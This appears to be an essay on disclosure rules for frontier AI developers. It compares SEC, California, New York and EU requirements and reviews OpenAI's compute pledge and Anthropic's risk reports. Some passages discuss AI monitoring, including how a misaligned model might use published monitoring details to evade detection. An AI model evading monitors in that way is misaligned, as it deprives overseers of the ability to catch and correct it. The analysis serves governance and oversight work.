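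In the third version, Marram keeps the description of its processes and replaces the board's sentence with figures:

> At the end of the year, 140 of our 3,500 employees (4%) worked mainly on safety, compared with 120 of 2,000 (6%) a year earlier. Safety work used 3% of our computing power, down from 5%. These figures include testing for dangerous abilities, research on controlling models, monitoring, and safeguards against misuse, but not the security of our computer systems.

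Only this version lets a reader see a change. Marram's total staff grew by 1,500 over the year, while its safety staff grew by only 20.

The computing figures are easier to misread. If Marram's total computing power tripled during the year, the safety teams got 80% more of it than before, even though their share fell from 5% to 3%. Whether the lower share is a bad sign depends on how quickly the need for safety work grows as models get larger, which nobody really knows. The figures also don't show whether the 140 people do good work.

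### What AI laws already require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the closest of the AI laws to Item 106. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes it as requiring developers to disclose their governance and risk mitigation practices. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it identifies dangerous abilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The framework must also cover the governance practices that ensure staff carry it out.

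SB 53 is stricter than the SEC's rule in that it requires a large developer in California to have a framework and follow it, while the words "if any" in Item 106 let a company have no process. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

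Requiring developers to follow the framework gives them a reason to promise little in it. Calvin accused Anthropic of creating, alongside its older safety policy, a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. The SolarWinds ruling gave companies' lawyers a similar reason to avoid specific statements about security.

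New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final amendments in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments brought the law closer to California's, partly by defining large developers by revenue instead of computing power. The final version also leaves out third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

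A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act, according to Davis Polk. The department already requires the boards of banks and insurers to confirm that cybersecurity has sufficient resources, but the act does not extend that duty to AI developers.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to regulating resources. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can choose to follow it or show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A measure in the code's safety and security chapter (European Commission, 2025) requires a developer's management body to oversee whether the people responsible for managing severe risks have resources that suit those risks. The measure names four kinds of resources: staff, money, access to information and computing power.

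| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description of processes | Published framework | Published framework | Framework for the regulator, with a public summary where needed to assess or reduce risks |
| Serious incidents | To a state emergency office, usually within 15 days | To the new state office within 72 hours | To the EU's AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
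| Resources | No requirement | No requirement | Must be appropriate, but no set amount and no duty to publish the total |

The Code's resource measure resembles the budget duty in DORA, the EU's law for financial companies, in that it gives the regulator some information but gives the public no figure. In its report on each model, a developer must tell the AI Office what access and other resources its evaluation teams had, but the public may never see this information.

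The public also learns little from the incident rules. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, whereas anyone can read an Item 1.05 filing. According to IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, a report under the RAISE Act must contain the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A regulator could learn from such a report that a monitoring system had failed, but not that only three people were running it, unless the developer chose to mention that.

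Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including safety, accountability and governance, and found only partial or vague alignment. It called the regime "foundational but limited" and asked whether disclosure-centred regulation can deal adequately with catastrophic risk.

### What developers tell investors

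Several frontier developers are also registered with the SEC. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have been registrants for years. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, listed its shares in June 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to follow in 2027.

Anthropic applied to list its shares on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its governance in detail. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust can generally elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board. The trust's members have no financial stake, and their expertise is meant to include AI safety. The seven co-founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

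An investor can learn from Anthropic's S-1 who could overrule whom in a dispute over safety, but not how much computing power the safety teams receive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The SEC does not require Item 106 disclosures in registration statements such as the S-1, so Anthropic would first have to make them in an annual report.

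Safety costs could become material sooner at a developer than security costs do at most companies. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If a developer with commitments of that size gave 5% of the computing power to safety, that share would cost $40 billion. If the developer then decided to halve that share, management might well have to explain the decision in MD&A as a known trend. The developer could still leave its level of safety spending undisclosed, as the parcel company could with its existing security budget.

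In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee proposed a disclosure that looks more like Item 106. According to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), companies would define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report material effects of using it in their own operations and in products for consumers. Free Writings & Perspectives, a securities law blog, reports that some members dissented and that the recommendations seemed similar in spirit to the cybersecurity rules.

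The draft recommendation excerpted in TheCorporateCounsel.net's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025) would have added AI disclosure to existing items of Regulation S-K, including the cybersecurity rule's Item 106. The committee was mainly thinking of companies that use AI. A frontier developer following the recommendation might name the board committee that oversees AI and explain how AI affects its business, without reporting how many people work on model safety.

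The SEC probably won't adopt even this much soon, because Atkins prefers what he called "current principles-based rules", as quoted by the law firm Nelson Mullins. The D&O Diary also doubted that the SEC would act, but said the recommendations gave companies a useful guide to good practice.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, the month the SEC adopted its rule, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, in May 2024.

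Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six people familiar with the team's work and reported that it never received anything close to that share. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and the team's were far smaller than the pledge implied. The company's leaders also routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

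The 20% figure made the shortfall much easier to report, because a journalist could ask whether the team got what OpenAI had promised. If OpenAI had promised only "adequate resources", Leike's complaint would have been one side of an argument about what counts as adequate.

But the promise was vague. One source told Kahn that nobody explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the total in the last year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little by May 2024 and still claimed to be on schedule.

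The base of the percentage was also easy to misunderstand. OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, and developers' computing power has grown quickly since. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing power in the first year, doubles its use every year, and promises 20% of the first year's amount to safety. It will use 1,500 units over four years, and the promised 20 units will be 1.3% of that total. Someone who remembered only "20%" would expect 300 units, 15 times as much.

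A later figure has the same weakness. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1–2% of computing power. If that means 1–2% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the team got a tiny part of what it was promised, but the shortfall was smaller if the figure is a share of a much larger later total. Kahn's sources used the July 2023 base and said the team came nowhere near 20% of it.

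A disclosure rule could avoid much of this by making developers report what share of the computing power they used in the past year went to safety teams. Someone would still have to check the figure. The public learned about the shortfall only because people were willing to talk to a reporter, at a time when departing employees risked losing their shares in the company if they criticised it.

### Why descriptions might be enough

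One good reason for lawmakers to keep using the process form is that it adapts more easily as the technology changes. A staff count made sense when people did nearly all the research, but Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, according to Calvin's list. A safety researcher who directs 50 AI agents counts as one employee. The share of computing power would include the agents' work, but a rule written around headcount in 2023 would already need revising, unlike a requirement to describe how the developer manages risk.

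Describing processes also costs companies little. This mattered to the SEC, whose rule covers thousands of companies, many of them small. Cost matters less for laws like SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Those companies track their computing power closely because it is expensive.

The best argument for descriptions is that there is no agreed definition of safety work. Teaching a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions is clearly safety work, but teaching it to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. If Marram also counted the 210 engineers who do this as safety staff, the safety share of its employees would rise from 4% to 10% without anyone changing jobs. The clothing retailers Alder and Birch had the same trouble with security budgets, but at least both were trying to measure the cost of protecting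 their own systems.

Marram's third disclosure deals with part of the problem by listing what it counts. Readers could then compare one year with the next, but would need to be careful when comparing Marram with a rival.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Without such measures, readers might mistake a safety share for a measure of risk, when it measures effort. An auditor could check the share against staff lists and computing logs, which makes it easier to verify than a statement that the board considers the resources adequate.

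The SEC probably left budgets out of its rule partly because it didn't want to influence how companies manage cybersecurity. That reason doesn't apply to the AI laws in California and New York, which lawmakers passed to reduce the risk of catastrophes. If publishing the low share of its resources that goes to safety embarrassed a developer into hiring more safety researchers, lawmakers would probably welcome the change, unless the developer had only given existing staff new job titles.

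Amodei's defence of Anthropic suggests that developers also see cost as evidence of commitment. He answered Calvin by listing safety measures that he said had been very costly to the company commercially, including strong safeguards against biological weapons. A company can choose which examples to list, but if it had to report the same kind of figure every year, it couldn't leave out the bad years.

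### Attackers and competitors

The objectors' main concern in 2022, that disclosure would help attackers, applies less to safety resources than to security processes. Learning that 4% of Marram's staff work on safety wouldn't tell a criminal how to steal its model weights. Someone who wants to misuse a model can learn much more by testing its safeguards directly than by comparing headcounts. A spy might learn slightly more if Marram also published the size of its security team, but Marram could leave that team out of the safety figure.

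Detailed process descriptions could be more dangerous. A developer that explained exactly which internal actions its monitoring system flags would help an employee who wanted to steal the weights. Models also learn from public text, so a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, might use the description to avoid detection. Security is therefore a reason to prefer publishing a percentage over a full account of how monitoring works.

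Competitors are a more serious concern than attackers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help rivals move faster.

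Total computing power could be sensitive because rivals could use it to estimate how large a model a company is training. A percentage would reveal less. If Marram reported that it used 3% of its computing power for safety, a rival could not work out the total without also knowing how much it used for safety. Marram could publish the percentage and give the underlying amounts only to the regulator.

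METR's project also suggests that outsiders can check such amounts. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data that included headcount and training compute. A check on the share of staff and computing power that went to safety would need some of the same records, though METR was not auditing a safety budget.

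### What the public version left out

A long, detailed published description can still give readers the wrong impression. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is far more thorough than a typical Item 106 disclosure. A separate appendix describes how the company monitors internal use of its models, how it evaluates that monitoring, and the main limitations. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low.

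Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that conclusion for METR using the internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

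The reviewers based their work only on the internal report, which they described as relatively lightweight access. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although METR says Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of METR's conclusions changed. Even so, the review is good evidence against relying on published descriptions alone. The public could read how the monitoring worked, but the reviewers changed their view of it after seeing particular cases.

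A resource disclosure would have helped only a little. If Anthropic had published the number of people who check its monitoring alerts, a reader might have suspected that there were too few. But the reviewers learned from examples, which are closer to outcome disclosures. Similarly, in the hospital study by Angst and colleagues, the number of security systems a hospital had was a poor predictor of whether it would avoid breaches.

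A second case from the same report is Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research, which Brinsa (2026) compared across the public and private versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that its research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

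Both versions could be accurate, but a reader of the public one could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When a company is that close to a threshold, the figure is more useful than a statement about whether the threshold has been crossed.

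### Harm to people who own no shares

The SEC's rule is for investors, which is probably its biggest weakness as a model for AI. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so it could pay for $1 billion of damage with less than 1% of that. Lost customers and new regulation would probably cost it far more. But if a disaster caused $500 billion of damage, shareholders could lose no more than the value of their shares, and other people would bear the rest.

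Farrow's point that the Gordon–Loeb model counts only the company's own losses therefore matters much more for AI safety. When thieves steal the parcel company's customer records, the company pays a large part of the cost through repairs, lawsuits and lost business. But an AI developer's shareholders might rationally prefer to spend less on safety than the public would want. A disclosure limited to what those shareholders consider material could omit what the public most needs to know.

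SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid this by making developers publish their frameworks whether or not investors would find them material. Lawmakers could use the same approach for resources. Marram would report its safety share even if no shareholder cared, and the report would go to both the public and a regulator with the power to check it.

Inspections would be more practical for AI than for cybersecurity. The SEC could hardly inspect the security of the thousands of companies that file with it. The experts who drafted the EU Code's safety and security chapter assumed that its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. At METR's level of effort, a regulator would need about eight full-time staff to spend eleven weeks a year at each of 15 developers.
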